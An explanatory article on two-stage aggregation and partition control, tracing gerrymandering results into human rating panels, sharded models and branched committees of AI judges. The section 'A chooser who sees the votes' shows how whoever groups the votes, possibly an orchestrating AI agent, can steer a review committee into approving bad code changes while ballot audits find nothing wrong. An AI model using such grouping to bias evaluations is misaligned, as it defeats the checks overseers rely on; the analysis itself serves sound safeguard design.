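# How the grouping of raters, training data and AI models can steer two-stage aggregation

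## Two-stage aggregation and control by partition

Two-stage aggregation combines judgments within groups, then combines the group results into one outcome. National elections with districts work this way, and so do many systems that train, test or run AI models. The outcome can depend on who is in which group. Suppose nine people in three groups of three vote between A and B, four for A and five for B. Each group chooses by majority, and the option that wins more groups wins overall. If the four A votes fall 2, 2 and 0 across the groups, A wins two groups and therefore wins overall, although B has more votes. If they fall 3, 1 and 0, A wins only one group and B wins overall. Swapping an A voter in the first group's place for a B voter can therefore change the outcome without anyone changing their vote, as when the second group's A voter trades places with the first group's B voter.

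A partition divides all the voters (or raters, data points or models) into groups so that each belongs to exactly one. The chooser is the person, organisation or AI system that decides on the partition. The pooled result is the outcome of counting all the same judgments together, which here is a 5–4 win for B. Nine people can form three groups of three in 280 ways, and A wins in 60 of them. If the chooser draws the groups by lot, A therefore wins about 21 percent of the time, but a chooser who knows the votes and prefers A can always pick one of those 60.

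People who build AI systems have to merge conflicting judgments at many points. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, trace such decisions through the whole development of a machine-learning system, including the step where annotators disagree about a label. Several common designs group first:

- Human feedback often comes from panels of raters, people whose judgments of AI outputs serve for training or evaluation, and the average of each panel becomes one training target among many.
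- An engineer may split a training set into shards, train a separate model on each shard and let the models vote on every new case.
- An orchestrator, a program or AI agent that assigns work to other agents and combines what they return, may arrange models in branches and take one verdict from each branch.

### Changing the structure and leaving the votes alone

Computational social choice, the field that applies computer science to voting and other collective decisions, has studied choices of this kind since 1992, when Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick published *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* They imagined a chair who runs the election and knows every voter's preferences. The chair cannot change those preferences, but changes the structure of the election to make a favoured candidate win. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) list the seven kinds of control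 that the 1992 paper examined: adding candidates, suppressing candidates, two ways of dividing the candidates into rounds, adding voters, suppressing voters, and partitioning voters. Their own analysis covers the opposite problem, in which the chair only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning.

The list has since grown. In *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) count 44 standard types, 24 of which involve partitioning either voters or candidates. Much of the growth comes from variations in the chair's goal and in how ties are treated.

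It is a strong assumption that the chair knows every vote. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend it with the example of a university department where, after long discussions, most people know everyone's position. They also argue that a model allowing any level of information includes the fully informed chair as a special case, so a problem that is hard for that chair is at least as hard in the wider model.

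Partition control means choosing the partition to obtain or prevent a particular outcome without changing any votes. In *Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections*, Zorn (2025) distinguishes control from two other forms of tampering: manipulation, in which voters cast dishonest ballots, and bribery, in which an outsider with a limited budget changes how people vote. In the nine-vote example, paying one B voter to switch would change the pooled count to 5–4 for A. Removing two B voters would make it 4–3, and adding two A voters would make it 6–5. Partition control leaves the pooled count at 5–4 for B, so an auditor who checked only the ballots would find nothing wrong.

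The political version of this is gerrymandering, and *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* (Maushagen and Rothe) presents the 1992 partition problem as a model of it. One standard gerrymandering technique is packing, which concentrates the other side's votes in a few districts. The 2, 2, 0 split packs B's supporters by putting three of the five in one group, where two would have been enough to win. The other two are in separate groups, and each is outvoted there.

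The nine-vote example takes a majority of group majorities, without the final vote that the 1992 model has. *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) explains that in the 1992 model, two groups of voters put forward candidates and then the whole electorate votes again on those candidates. Because of this difference, results about one model do not automatically carry over to the other.

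### What a group passes on

Grouping matters only when the groups' reports omit information needed to compute the pooled result. If the reports together determine that result, a second stage that uses them fully will produce it under every partition, so whoever chooses the partition has nothing to gain.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, checked this exhaustively for nine AI workers in three branches. Each worker casts a yes-or-no vote, which gives 512 possible patterns. Each branch has a lead that receives three votes and forwards either the branch's majority or its number of positive votes. When the leads forward majorities, the final verdict differs from the pooled majority on 54 of the 512 patterns. Half of these have four positive votes split 2, 2, 0, like the A votes above, and the other half are their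 mirror images, with five positive votes split 1, 1, 3. When the leads forward counts, the verdict matches the pooled majority on every pattern, because the three counts add up to the total. A count takes two bits and a majority takes one, so forwarding counts raises the whole system's traffic only from 12 bits to 15, and the final node still receives three messages rather than nine.

Averages behave in the same way. If each group forwards the sum of its scores and the number of its members, the second stage can divide the total score by the total number of people. If each A vote scores 1 and each B vote scores 0, the pooled mean is 4/9, or 0.44, however the chooser arranges the groups. Forwarding only the group means is riskier. With three groups of three, the average of the group means is still 0.44. But if one A voter is alone in a group and the other eight people are together, the group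 means are 1 and 0.375, and their unweighted average is 0.69. A designer may have good reasons to let a small group count as much as a large one, but the result then depends on how people are grouped.

Database engineers met the same problem when they wanted to compute grand totals from subtotals. Gray, Bosworth and colleagues (1996), in *Data Cube*, sorted summary functions by what each part of the data has to hand over. Write *F* for the function wanted on all the data. The convenient case is one where

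*F*(all the data) = *H*(*G*(group 1), …, *G*(group *m*))

and each group's summary *G* has a fixed size, however large the group. For a count, a sum, a minimum or a maximum, one number per group is enough. An average needs two, the sum and the count. For a median or a most frequent value, no summary of fixed size works in general.

Whether grouping changes the result depends on the aggregation function. With votes scored as 1 and 0, the pooled median of the nine votes is 0, since five of them are 0. In the 2, 2, 0 split, the group medians are 1, 1 and 0, so the median of group medians is 1, even though the average of group means stays at 0.44. Groups could again avoid this problem by forwarding counts, because each vote has only two possible values. When raters give finely graded scores, a group may have to forward its whole list before anyone can compute the exact pooled median.

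When groups pass on too little information about their votes, whoever chooses the grouping can sometimes change the result. This isn't possible if eight of the nine votes go to B, because no division into threes lets A win even one group. Passing on full counts doesn't prevent manipulation if the second stage still scores only the number of groups won.

Bervoets and Merlin (2011), in *Gerrymander-proof representative democracies*, asked whether a voting rule could make the outcome independent of how voters are grouped when the second stage receives only the winner from each group, with no information about group sizes or margins. They also required that a group whose members all agree report the option they agree on. Any rule that meets these conditions either produces the same winner however people vote or lets every single voter overturn an otherwise unanimous electorate. With two candidates,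 the only possible rule besides a fixed winner is one under which one candidate wins only with every vote and the other wins otherwise.

Relaxing the requirement so that it applies only to single-member groups allows one more family of rules, which Bervoets and Merlin call strange. Under one such rule, A wins whenever the number of A votes is odd. This rule is useless for making decisions, but it shows why the exceptions exist. One yes-or-no answer per group is enough to determine whether anyone in the whole electorate voted for B, or whether the number of A votes is odd, but not whether A has a majority.

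Their setting allows groups of very different sizes to count equally, but weighting each group by its size does not always help. It changes nothing for the nine votes, since the groups are already equal. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) shows that the difficulty is general when groups pass on a ranking of the options. Mori's test replaces each member's ranking with the group's ranking, so that a group of five counts five times, and requires the final ranking to stay the same for every partition. Ordinary averages pass the corresponding test for numbers. For rankings of four or more options, with no upper limit on the number of voters, no rule passes the test while also respecting unanimous preferences and treating all voters alike and all options alike.

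One of Mori's examples uses the Borda count, a rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. One voter prefers x to everything else, one is indifferent among all the options, and one prefers y to everything else. When all three rankings are pooled, x and y tie. If the x supporter and the indifferent voter form a group, the group's ranking has x on top. That ranking counts twice because the group has two members, so the indifferent voter is counted as a second supporter of x, and x beats y. If the group had forwarded its point totals instead of its ranking, adding the third voter's points would have given the pooled totals, and x and y would still have tied.

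### An effect of grouping and its deliberate use

Saying that grouping "steers" a result can mean that the grouping changes the outcome, or that somebody chose the grouping in order to change it. Comparing the grouped outcome with the pooled outcome of the same judgments is enough to show the effect. Showing that the choice was deliberate requires evidence of what the chooser wanted, knew and could control.

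Many groupings are not designed to steer the result. The branches that Krishnamaneni and Kurni analyse are an engineering layout, and nobody in their model arranges the workers to obtain a particular verdict. Bervoets and Merlin mention American students, who can vote either in their home state or in the state where they study, and whose separate decisions also move votes between groups. By contrast, *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who uses people's past judgments to decide who will rate which item, in order to push a model's scores up or down. Everyone in that setting answers truthfully. This is closely related to partition control, but the collector assigns people to items instead of partitioning one electorate.

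A single outcome rarely shows whether the groups were rigged on purpose. In the nine-vote example, randomly drawn groups give the 2, 2, 0 split about one time in five, and the result looks exactly like a rigged one. Repeated outcomes are stronger evidence. If ten such votes, each 5–4 for B and each with freshly drawn groups, all went to A, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in five million.

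The pooled result is a baseline for comparison, not automatically the right answer. When voters are equally reliable, right more often than wrong, and err independently, pooling is more likely to be right. With workers who each err 20 percent of the time, Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculate an error rate of 1.96 percent for the pooled majority and 3.02 percent for the majority of branch majorities. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, reach the same conclusion for simple environments in a model of animal groups such as fish schools, where subgroups form without anyone choosing them. When each subgroup passes on only its majority decision, the minority votes are lost, and the whole group decides about as well as a smaller undivided one would.

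When many animals respond to the same cues, however, adding members improves accuracy in their model only up to some group size. Beyond that, the shared cues dominate the vote and accuracy falls. A large group that splits into subgroups then tends to decide better than one that pools every vote, because it behaves like a smaller group.

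## Majority of group majorities: how few raters can decide

Four votes out of nine can win when each group of three reports only its majority. The same reasoning gives the smallest winning minority for larger numbers of raters. Let *m* groups of *g* raters choose between A and B, with *m* and *g* both odd so that nobody has to break a tie. A needs (*m* + 1)/2 groups to win overall, and (*g* + 1)/2 votes to win each of them. A needs no votes in the remaining groups. The smallest number of votes that can win is therefore

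(*m* + 1)(*g* + 1)/4.

This is ¼(1 + 1/*m*)(1 + 1/*g*) of all *mg* votes, which approaches one quarter as the groups become larger and more numerous, so a side with nearly three quarters of the votes can lose. Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, traces this "25%–75% rule" to a passing remark by Schattschneider in 1942.

| Raters | Groups | Fewest votes that can win | Share | Votes for A at which the grouping can decide |
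|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 groups of 3 | 4 | 44% | 4 to 5 |
| 25 | 5 groups of 5 | 9 | 36% | 9 to 16 |
| 81 | 9 groups of 9 | 25 | 31% | 25 to 56 |
| 121 | 11 groups of 11 | 36 | 30% | 36 to 85 |

The last column comes from applying the formula to both sides. With 121 raters, A can win with 36 votes. B can too, so A can lose with 85. When A has from 36 to 85 votes, someone who knows the votes and can group the raters freely can produce either result.

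For a fixed number of raters, the minimum needed to decide the result is lowest when the number of groups equals the number of raters in each group. The formula multiplies out to (*mg* + *m* + *g* + 1)/4. Since *mg* is fixed, only the sum *m* + *g* can vary, and it is smallest when *m* and *g* are equal. In *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, Böttcher and Kernell (2021) give the example of 81 voters, where winning takes at least 41 votes without groups, 28 with three groups of 27, and 25 with nine groups of nine. They suggest that gerrymandering may be easier when the number of groups is close to the group size.

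Such small minorities rarely win by luck. When groups are random, the chance of winning falls from 21 percent for four supporters among nine people to 0.5 percent for nine among 25, and to less than one in a trillion for 36 among 121. Lanchier and Taylor (2013), in *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited*, derive a formula that gives these chances for any number of supporters. In the older model they revisit, each person's opinion is a separate random draw, so the number of supporters also varies by chance. Lanchier and Taylor fix that number, which makes the chance of winning rise more steeply with support, especially in small populations.

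American presidential elections mostly fit this picture, although states differ in size and in electoral votes. Miller counts three elections out of 46 since 1828 in which the candidate with fewer popular votes won. All three were among the 12 elections with a margin of up to about three percentage points. The exception is a hypothetical version of 1860, in which Miller gives all the votes cast for Abraham Lincoln's three opponents to a single opponent. Lincoln still wins, because only 11 electoral votes change sides. He had outright majorities in nearly every state he carried and almost no votes in the South, which is roughly the arrangement that a chooser would want, although nobody planned it.

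### Adding more levels

A minority can be smaller still if the winners of the groups are themselves put into groups, adding further levels of majority voting. With groups of three at every level, A needs to win two out of three at each level, so 2^*L* votes out of 3^*L* are enough for *L* levels. With three levels, this is 8 of 27. The 27 people form three branches of nine, and A wins two of the branches with four votes each, split 2, 2, 0 as before. With four levels, A needs 16 of 81 votes, compared with 25 when the same 81 people form nine groups of nine. The share needed is (2/3)^*L*, which approaches zero as levels are added.

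Computer scientists call this rule the recursive 3-majority function and study how many votes a program must read to be sure of the outcome. Magniez, Nayak and colleagues (2013), in *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority*, note that a program that never makes a mistake must read at least 2^*L* votes. This equals the size of the smallest winning minority, because 2^*L* agreeing votes in the right places settle the outcome and no smaller set of votes can.

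The number of levels can matter more than the number of people in a group. Take 729 voters:

| Structure | Fewest votes that can win | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 365 | 50% |
| Two levels, groups of 27 | 196 | 27% |
| Three levels, groups of 9 | 125 | 17% |
| Six levels, groups of 3 | 64 | 9% |

Böttcher and Kernell prove that, for a given number of levels, the minimum is lowest when the groups have the same size at every level, as they do here.

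When the groups are random, extra levels hurt a minority instead of helping it, because each level widens the majority's lead. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of Galam's voting models, gives the example of an opinion with 43 percent support. In random groups of three, its share falls to 40 percent after one level, 35 after two and 28 after three, and with enough levels it disappears. The eight supporters among 27 people would win in only about one in a thousand random arrangements. Adding levels therefore makes the outcome depend more on whether somebody arranged the groups.

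### What equal group sizes protect

The one-quarter limit for two levels holds only when the groups are of equal size. If the chooser can also set the sizes, A can win with (*m* + 1)/2 supporters, each alone in a group. For example, 121 people could be split into 11 groups, with six A supporters in groups of one and the other 115 people in five groups of 23. A then wins by six groups to five, with 6 votes against 115. With three groups, two people, each alone in a group, can outvote any number of others.

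A rule that allows moderately unequal groups falls in between. If all the sizes are odd, the chooser needs the fewest votes by winning the smallest (*m* + 1)/2 groups by one vote each. With 15 people, this takes six votes if there are three groups of five and four votes if the groups have 3, 3 and 9 people.

Another safeguard is to weight each group's verdict by its size. To win, A must then carry groups that together contain more than half of all the raters, with more than half the votes in each. A therefore needs more than a quarter of all the votes, whatever the group sizes. Whoever chooses the groups can still make A win with slightly fewer votes than equal groups would require. Among nine people, A can win with three votes in a single group of five, and among 121 people, with 31 votes in a group of 61.

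Unequal group sizes also affect accuracy when nobody is trying to steer the result. In simulations with independent voters, Kao and Couzin found that if every subgroup counts the same, grouping causes the smallest loss of accuracy when the subgroups are equal in size. Weighting subgroups by size reduced the loss overall. With weighting, the loss was greatest when sizes were moderately uneven. It was smaller when they were very uneven, because one very large subgroup with a matching weight behaves much like an undivided vote.

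### Twelve annotators in three groups of four

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a majority of group majorities to evaluate image and video generators. Their paper, *SIPO*, presents a way to train diffusion models, a common type of image and video generator, on people's preferences. They recruited 12 annotators and prepared 200 text prompts. Each annotator saw the prompt with two models' outputs side by side in random order, without being told which model had produced which, and chose the better output or "tie".

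Yang and colleagues split the annotators into three groups of four. Every group judged all 200 comparisons, with the annotators working individually. Each group's label was the majority choice of its four members, or a tie if they split evenly. The final label was the one shared by at least two groups, or a tie if all three groups differed. The researchers say they chose this design to reduce the influence of outlier judgments and to check whether different subsets of annotators have consistent preferences.

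Two invented examples show how the grouping could change a label under these rules:

| Total votes, A–B | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | All 12 votes together | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 2–2, tie | 2–2, tie | 0–4, B | B wins | Tie |
| 6–6 | 3–1, A | 3–1, A | 0–4, B | Tie | A wins |

In the first example, B has twice as many votes as A, but two of the three groups report a tie, so the final label is a tie. In the second, A and B have the same number of votes, but A wins. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so over 200 prompts, either change from the result of the total vote would add a quarter of a percentage point to A's win rate.

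These outcomes can also arise by chance. If four of the 12 annotators prefer A and the groups are random, the final label is a tie 22 percent of the time, and otherwise B wins. With random groups and a 6–6 split, A and B each win about 5 percent of the time.

If all 12 raters pick A or B, a minority cannot win outright, because A needs three votes in each of two groups, which is already half the total. A minority might win if some raters vote "tie". Suppose two groups each give two votes to A, one to B and one to "tie", while the third gives all four to B. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether two votes out of four are enough to win a group. If they are, A wins overall with four votes to B's six.

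Yang and colleagues report no such steering, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone formed the groups with the votes in mind. The same three groups judged every prompt, so nobody could have tailored the grouping to each prompt.

Treating ties as a separate label at least favours neither model. Lanchier and Taylor analyse groups of four in which ties always go to the status quo. With 16 people and two levels of voting, the status quo can win with four votes, while the challenger needs at least nine. In large populations with many levels and random groups, the challenger almost always loses unless its support exceeds about 77 percent.

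### Why independent voters do better undivided

The examples so far concern preferences, where no option need be correct. When one option is correct, grouping can make the result less reliable even if nobody steers it. Boland proved in 1989 that if each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct option, and voters err independently, a majority of group majorities is less reliable than an undivided majority of the same voters. As Georgiou (2015) summarises in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms*, this is because splitting voters into teams lowers the number of votes needed to win. A mistaken minority therefore has more ways to prevail. Böttcher and Kernell extend the proof to any number of levels of grouping.

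This follows from pairing each pattern of right and wrong votes with its mirror image, in which every vote is reversed. Under either rule, exactly one pattern in each pair gives the right verdict. If voters are right more than half the time, the pattern with more right votes is the more likely one, and an undivided majority is always right on that pattern. A majority of group majorities is right on the less likely pattern in some pairs, so it is right less often overall. If voters are right less than half the time, the comparison reverses, and at exactly one half the two rules are equally reliable.

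For nine voters in threes, the rules disagree only on the 27 patterns split 2, 2, 0 and their 27 mirror images. If *p* is the chance that a voter is right and *q* = 1 − *p*, the loss in accuracy is

27*p*⁴*q*⁴(*p* − *q*).

At *p* = 0.8 the loss is 1.06 percentage points, the gap between the two error rates that Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated for AI workers. The loss peaks at 2.2 points when *p* = 2/3. At *p* = 0.6, nine voters in threes are right 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for nine undivided voters and 71.0 percent for seven. Grouping here lowers accuracy almost as much as removing two voters would.

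Boland also showed that many small groups are right more often than a few large ones when the number of groups and the group size are swapped, as with five groups of three and three groups of five. The difference can be tiny. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, both arrangements are right about 76.2 percent of the time, and they differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A single majority vote of all 15 people is right 78.7 percent of the time.

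Making the groups smaller can lower accuracy. Kao and Couzin found in simulations that, with independent voters, accuracy is lowest when a population of *N* is split into about √*N* groups of √*N* members, and Böttcher and Kernell later proved this for large populations. This is also the arrangement in which the fewest votes can win.

### When grouping guards against outliers

Yang and colleagues wanted to reduce the influence of outliers. One extreme score can shift an average a lot, but a rater who votes badly still has only one vote. Georgiou makes a similar point about combining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Under majority voting and related rules, a single severe error has little effect on the result, and the effect shrinks as more classifiers are added. A vote without groups therefore already gives some protection against outliers, and grouping is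 only worthwhile for this purpose if it gives more.

One unreliable rater among nine decides an undivided vote only if the other eight split 4–4. With three groups of three, that rater decides the outcome only if the other two members of the group disagree with each other and the other two groups also disagree. If the other eight raters are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that the unreliable rater decides the outcome is 23.2 percent in an undivided vote and 21.9 percent with groups. If they are each right 80 percent of the time, the chance is 4.6 percent undivided and 6.0 percent with groups. The chances are equal when the other raters are right two thirds of the time, so grouping reduces a single outlier's influence only when the others are less reliable than that.

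Several outliers can do more damage, and then it matters where they are. Suppose three of the nine raters always choose the wrong option and the other six are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another:

| Position of the three outliers | Chance under random grouping | Verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 4% | 80% |
| One in each group | 32% | 70% |
| Two in one group, one in another | 64% | 57% |
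| Average over random groups | | 62% |
| No groups | | 66% |

Grouping helps most when all the outliers are in one group, because they can spoil only one of the three group verdicts. It also helps when there is one outlier in each group. Four right votes can then be enough if they form a majority in two of the groups, whereas a vote without groups takes five. The most common arrangement does the most harm, because two outliers control one group and the third weakens another. On average, random groups do slightly worse than no groups.

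A designer who knew that certain raters shared a misunderstanding could put them all in one group, but could also correct the misunderstanding or leave those raters out. Yang and colleagues did something like the last of these when they discarded responses from annotators who clearly ignored the instructions, for example by choosing the same side in almost every comparison. This removes the outliers' influence however the remaining annotators are grouped.

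Grouping can also help if a group of less reliable people casts more votes than each of the other groups. In an example from Böttcher and Kernell, two groups cast three votes each and a third casts five, because many members of the first two abstain. If voters in the first two groups are right 90 percent of the time and those in the third only 10 percent, a majority of groups gives the right verdict about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 68 percent when all 11 votes are counted together. The benefit depends on the poor judgments being concentrated in one group. If all the voters are equally reliable, uneven turnout gives grouping no advantage.

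Grouping may also help when raters tend to make the same mistakes. Kao and Couzin simulated 51 animals that often followed the same unreliable cue. The best two-level arrangement gave six animals a subgroup each and put the other 45 together in a seventh. Any four of those six could outvote everyone else, but the arrangement helped because it limited the effect of the shared cue. The 51 animals decided about as well as an undivided group of 18, though an undivided group of five would have done better still. Animals may have other reasons to stay in a large group, such as protection from predators, but the designer of an annotation study could use fewer raters or look for raters who make different mistakes.

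The other purpose that Yang and colleagues mention is to check whether subsets of annotators agree. A research team can do this by comparing the three group labels and still take the final label from all 12 votes.

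## Committees of AI models: branches, families and shared errors

Committees of AI models often have branches because one model cannot take in full reports from hundreds of others. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) expresses this limit in tokens, the units of text that models process. If *N* agents each send *m* tokens, a single final reader needs room for *Nm* tokens. In a tree where each node reads *b* messages, every node needs room for only *bm*. The paper also shows that without this limit, a single reader has at least as much information as the top of a tree.

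This is a good reason to have branch leads summarise long reports of evidence and arguments, but votes take up almost no space, so a designer can still send every vote to the top. Some designs send up each group's verdict instead. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one in which nested groups of agents vote by majority and representatives carry the results upward.

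### Nine agents in three branches

In the nine-worker model of Krishnamaneni and Kurni, forwarding verdicts instead of counts raised the error rate from 1.96 to 3.02 percent. The model also covers shared failures, such as when all nine workers rely on the same faulty document. These failures occur in 10 percent of cases, in which each worker errs 80 percent of the time instead of the usual 20. Across all cases, the pooled majority is wrong 11.57 percent of the time and the majority of branch majorities 12.42 percent. As before, forwarding counts removes the difference.

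Shared failures narrow the gap from 1.06 to 0.85 percentage points, because grouping helps a little when most workers are wrong. During a shared failure, the pooled majority errs 98.0 percent of the time and the grouped majority 97.0 percent. Grouping would reduce errors overall in this model only if such failures affected more than half of all cases. Even if workers erred two thirds of the time during a failure, the rate most favourable to grouping, failures would have to affect about a third of cases. The shared cue in Kao and Couzin's example of 51 animals was wrong half the time, which helps explain why grouping helped there.

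Forwarding verdicts also hides how close the vote was. If A wins two branches to one, it may have from four to seven of the nine votes. Krishnamaneni and Kurni use the margin to decide which cases a more reliable agent, the verifier, should check. In their main example, about 26 percent of cases split 5–4 or 6–3, and checking all of them lowers the error rate from 11.57 to 7.93 percent. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06 percent.

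If workers err 90 percent of the time during a shared failure, unanimous votes are wrong 24 percent of the time, and checking them first becomes better than checking close votes first. Either policy requires knowing the vote counts.

Common software makes branches easy to build. On 16 November 2026, Krishnamaneni and Kurni reviewed the official documentation of four Python frameworks for agent systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All four document a supervisor that directs workers. Developers can also build nested teams in all four, but must assemble them from other documented features, for example by placing one graph inside another in LangGraph. The review did not examine how often developers build such teams. The frameworks leave the rule for accepting a verdict to the developer, who therefore decides whether a branch forwards a verdict or a count.

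### A chooser who sees the votes

Krishnamaneni and Kurni fix the branches before anyone votes. Their assumptions also make it possible to calculate what happens if someone sees the votes first and then groups the workers to produce a wrong verdict. That person needs at least four wrong votes if the three branches are equal, and at least two if the branches have one, one and seven workers. In the table below, the figures for the pooled majority and for equal branches fixed in advance are Krishnamaneni and Kurni's, and the rest are calculated from their assumptions.

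| How the nine votes are combined | Wrong verdicts, independent errors | Wrong verdicts, shared failures in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | 1.96% | 11.57% |
| Equal branches, fixed in advance | 3.02% | 12.42% |
| Branches of 1, 1 and 7, fixed in advance | 5.07% | 14.05% |
| Equal branches, chosen after the vote | 8.56% | 17.68% |
| Branches of 1, 1 and 7, chosen after the vote | 56.4% | 60.7% |

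With equal branches, the chooser can change the result only when the vote splits 5–4. This happens in 252 of the 512 possible patterns, and the chooser can decide the result in all of them. Fixed branches overturn the majority in only 54 of these 252 patterns, or 21.4 percent.

A chooser can steer the committee without knowing which verdict is correct. Suppose the workers review changes to a program and the chooser always wants approval. With equal branches and independent errors, the committee approves 8.56 percent of the bad changes and rejects 0.31 percent of the good ones. If half the changes are good, the overall error rate is 4.4 percent, not far above the 3.02 percent for unrigged branches. The error rate alone may not reveal the steering, but about 97 percent of the mistakes would be wrongful approvals.

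### Nine judges, about two effective votes

These calculations assume that workers err independently outside a shared failure, but real models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judge models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct.

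All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that the majority of a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

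Kohli summarised the overlap as an effective number of votes. For each pair of judges, the correlation φ is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ̄,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges gave 2.18 effective votes. The share of judges who err therefore varies from item to item about as much as it would with two independent judges. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

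Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the human annotators agreed. Ten human labels per item amounted to about 5.8 effective votes.

Repeated answers from a single model overlap even more. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. When they sampled the same model several times with some randomness, they estimated a median correlation of 1.00 between its errors, and a majority vote of three samples was barely better than a single sample. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took five votes instead of one from a small model, and accuracy rose only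 from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

Correlation makes the committee less reliable, but it can also leave a chooser less to work with. Liu, Kong and Pei use a simple model in which all voters cast the same vote with probability *ρ* and otherwise vote independently. Applied to nine workers who each err 20 percent of the time, with *ρ* = 0.39 to match Kohli's average, it gives these error rates:

| How the nine votes are combined | Independent errors | *ρ* = 0.39 |
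|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Equal branches, fixed in advance | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Equal branches, chosen after the vote | 8.6% | 13.0% |

Most of the additional errors occur when all nine workers are wrong together, in which case the grouping makes no difference. The chooser adds 4 percentage points to the pooled error rate, compared with 6.6 when workers are independent.

With more levels of branches, correlation has another cost. Liu, Kong and Pei study trees in which a verdict may also get garbled on its way up. Call a voter's edge the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. If each node takes the majority of three votes and each vote flips in transit with probability *ε*, one level multiplies a small edge by about

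(1 − 2*ε*)(1.5 − 0.5*ρ*).

When this number is above 1, extra levels strengthen a weak signal. At 1 or below, accuracy falls towards chance as levels are added. The tree can tolerate flips in up to one sixth of messages when votes are independent, but in only about 12 percent when *ρ* = 0.39. Liu, Kong and Pei confirmed these thresholds in simulations of their own model, but did not run language models.

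### Where the correlated models sit

In the calculation above, every pair of workers is equally correlated, so how they are grouped makes no difference. If only some models share an error, the verdict can depend on how those models are distributed across the branches. Four models that share an error outvote five that are right when the four are split 2, 2 and 0 across the branches, but not when they are split 3, 1 and 0.

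Keeping similar models together is not always best. If the similar models are the five that are right, the committee will reach the wrong answer when three of them are in one branch and one is in each of the others.

A designer cannot know in advance whether a set of similar models will be right on a given case, but can compare average error rates. Suppose three of the nine models are near-copies that always vote alike. Every model errs 20 percent of the time, and apart from the copies all errors are independent:

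| Position of the three copies | Chance under random grouping | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All in one branch | 4% | 4.8% |
| One in each branch | 32% | 6.3% |
| Two in one branch, one in another | 64% | 8.9% |
| Average over random groupings | | 7.9% |
| No branches, nine votes | | 7.0% |
| No branches, one copy kept, seven votes | | 3.3% |

Keeping the copies in one branch gives fewer wrong verdicts than pooling all nine votes, because the branch limits the copies to one verdict out of three. Removing two of the copies reduces errors further and costs less to run. The table also shows that a chooser who knows which models are copies can raise the error rate from 4.8 to 8.9 percent without seeing any votes.

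*Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a real system with nine voters in three branches. The system labels sponsored segments in children's YouTube videos with details such as the product type or a possible breach of consumer law. Each branch has three models that share a design and were trained on largely overlapping data, so it resembles a small family. But the system pools all nine votes and generally accepts a label when at least five models choose it. If each branch instead cast a single vote for its majority choice, a label could pass with the support of only four models, two from each of two branches.

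The system scored best among 22 entries on two of the competition's three tasks. Steigerwald and colleagues also tried accepting legal warnings with four votes from anywhere in the committee, but they did not try branch verdicts. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.715 to 0.732 on their development data and fell from 0.651 to 0.648 on the hidden test. The lower threshold made little difference on the hidden test, but it accepted any four votes, whereas branch verdicts would let four votes win only if they were distributed among the branches in the right way.

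#### Discussion inside a branch

Models that start with different answers may converge when they debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared an initial vote among three agents with a vote after debate. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for agents based on Qwen and Gemma models but brought no clear gain for those based on Llama. In all cases, it made the three agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

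The same tendency could make forwarding counts ineffective as a safeguard, although the experiment had no branches. Suppose nine agents sit in three branches of three, with four wrong votes split 2, 2 and 0, and discussion moves every branch to its initial majority. The wrong votes become 3, 3 and 0, so the counts the leads forward add up to a 6–3 majority for the wrong answer, although the agents began 5–4 for the right one. To preserve the original pooled result, the leads would have to forward votes taken before the discussion.

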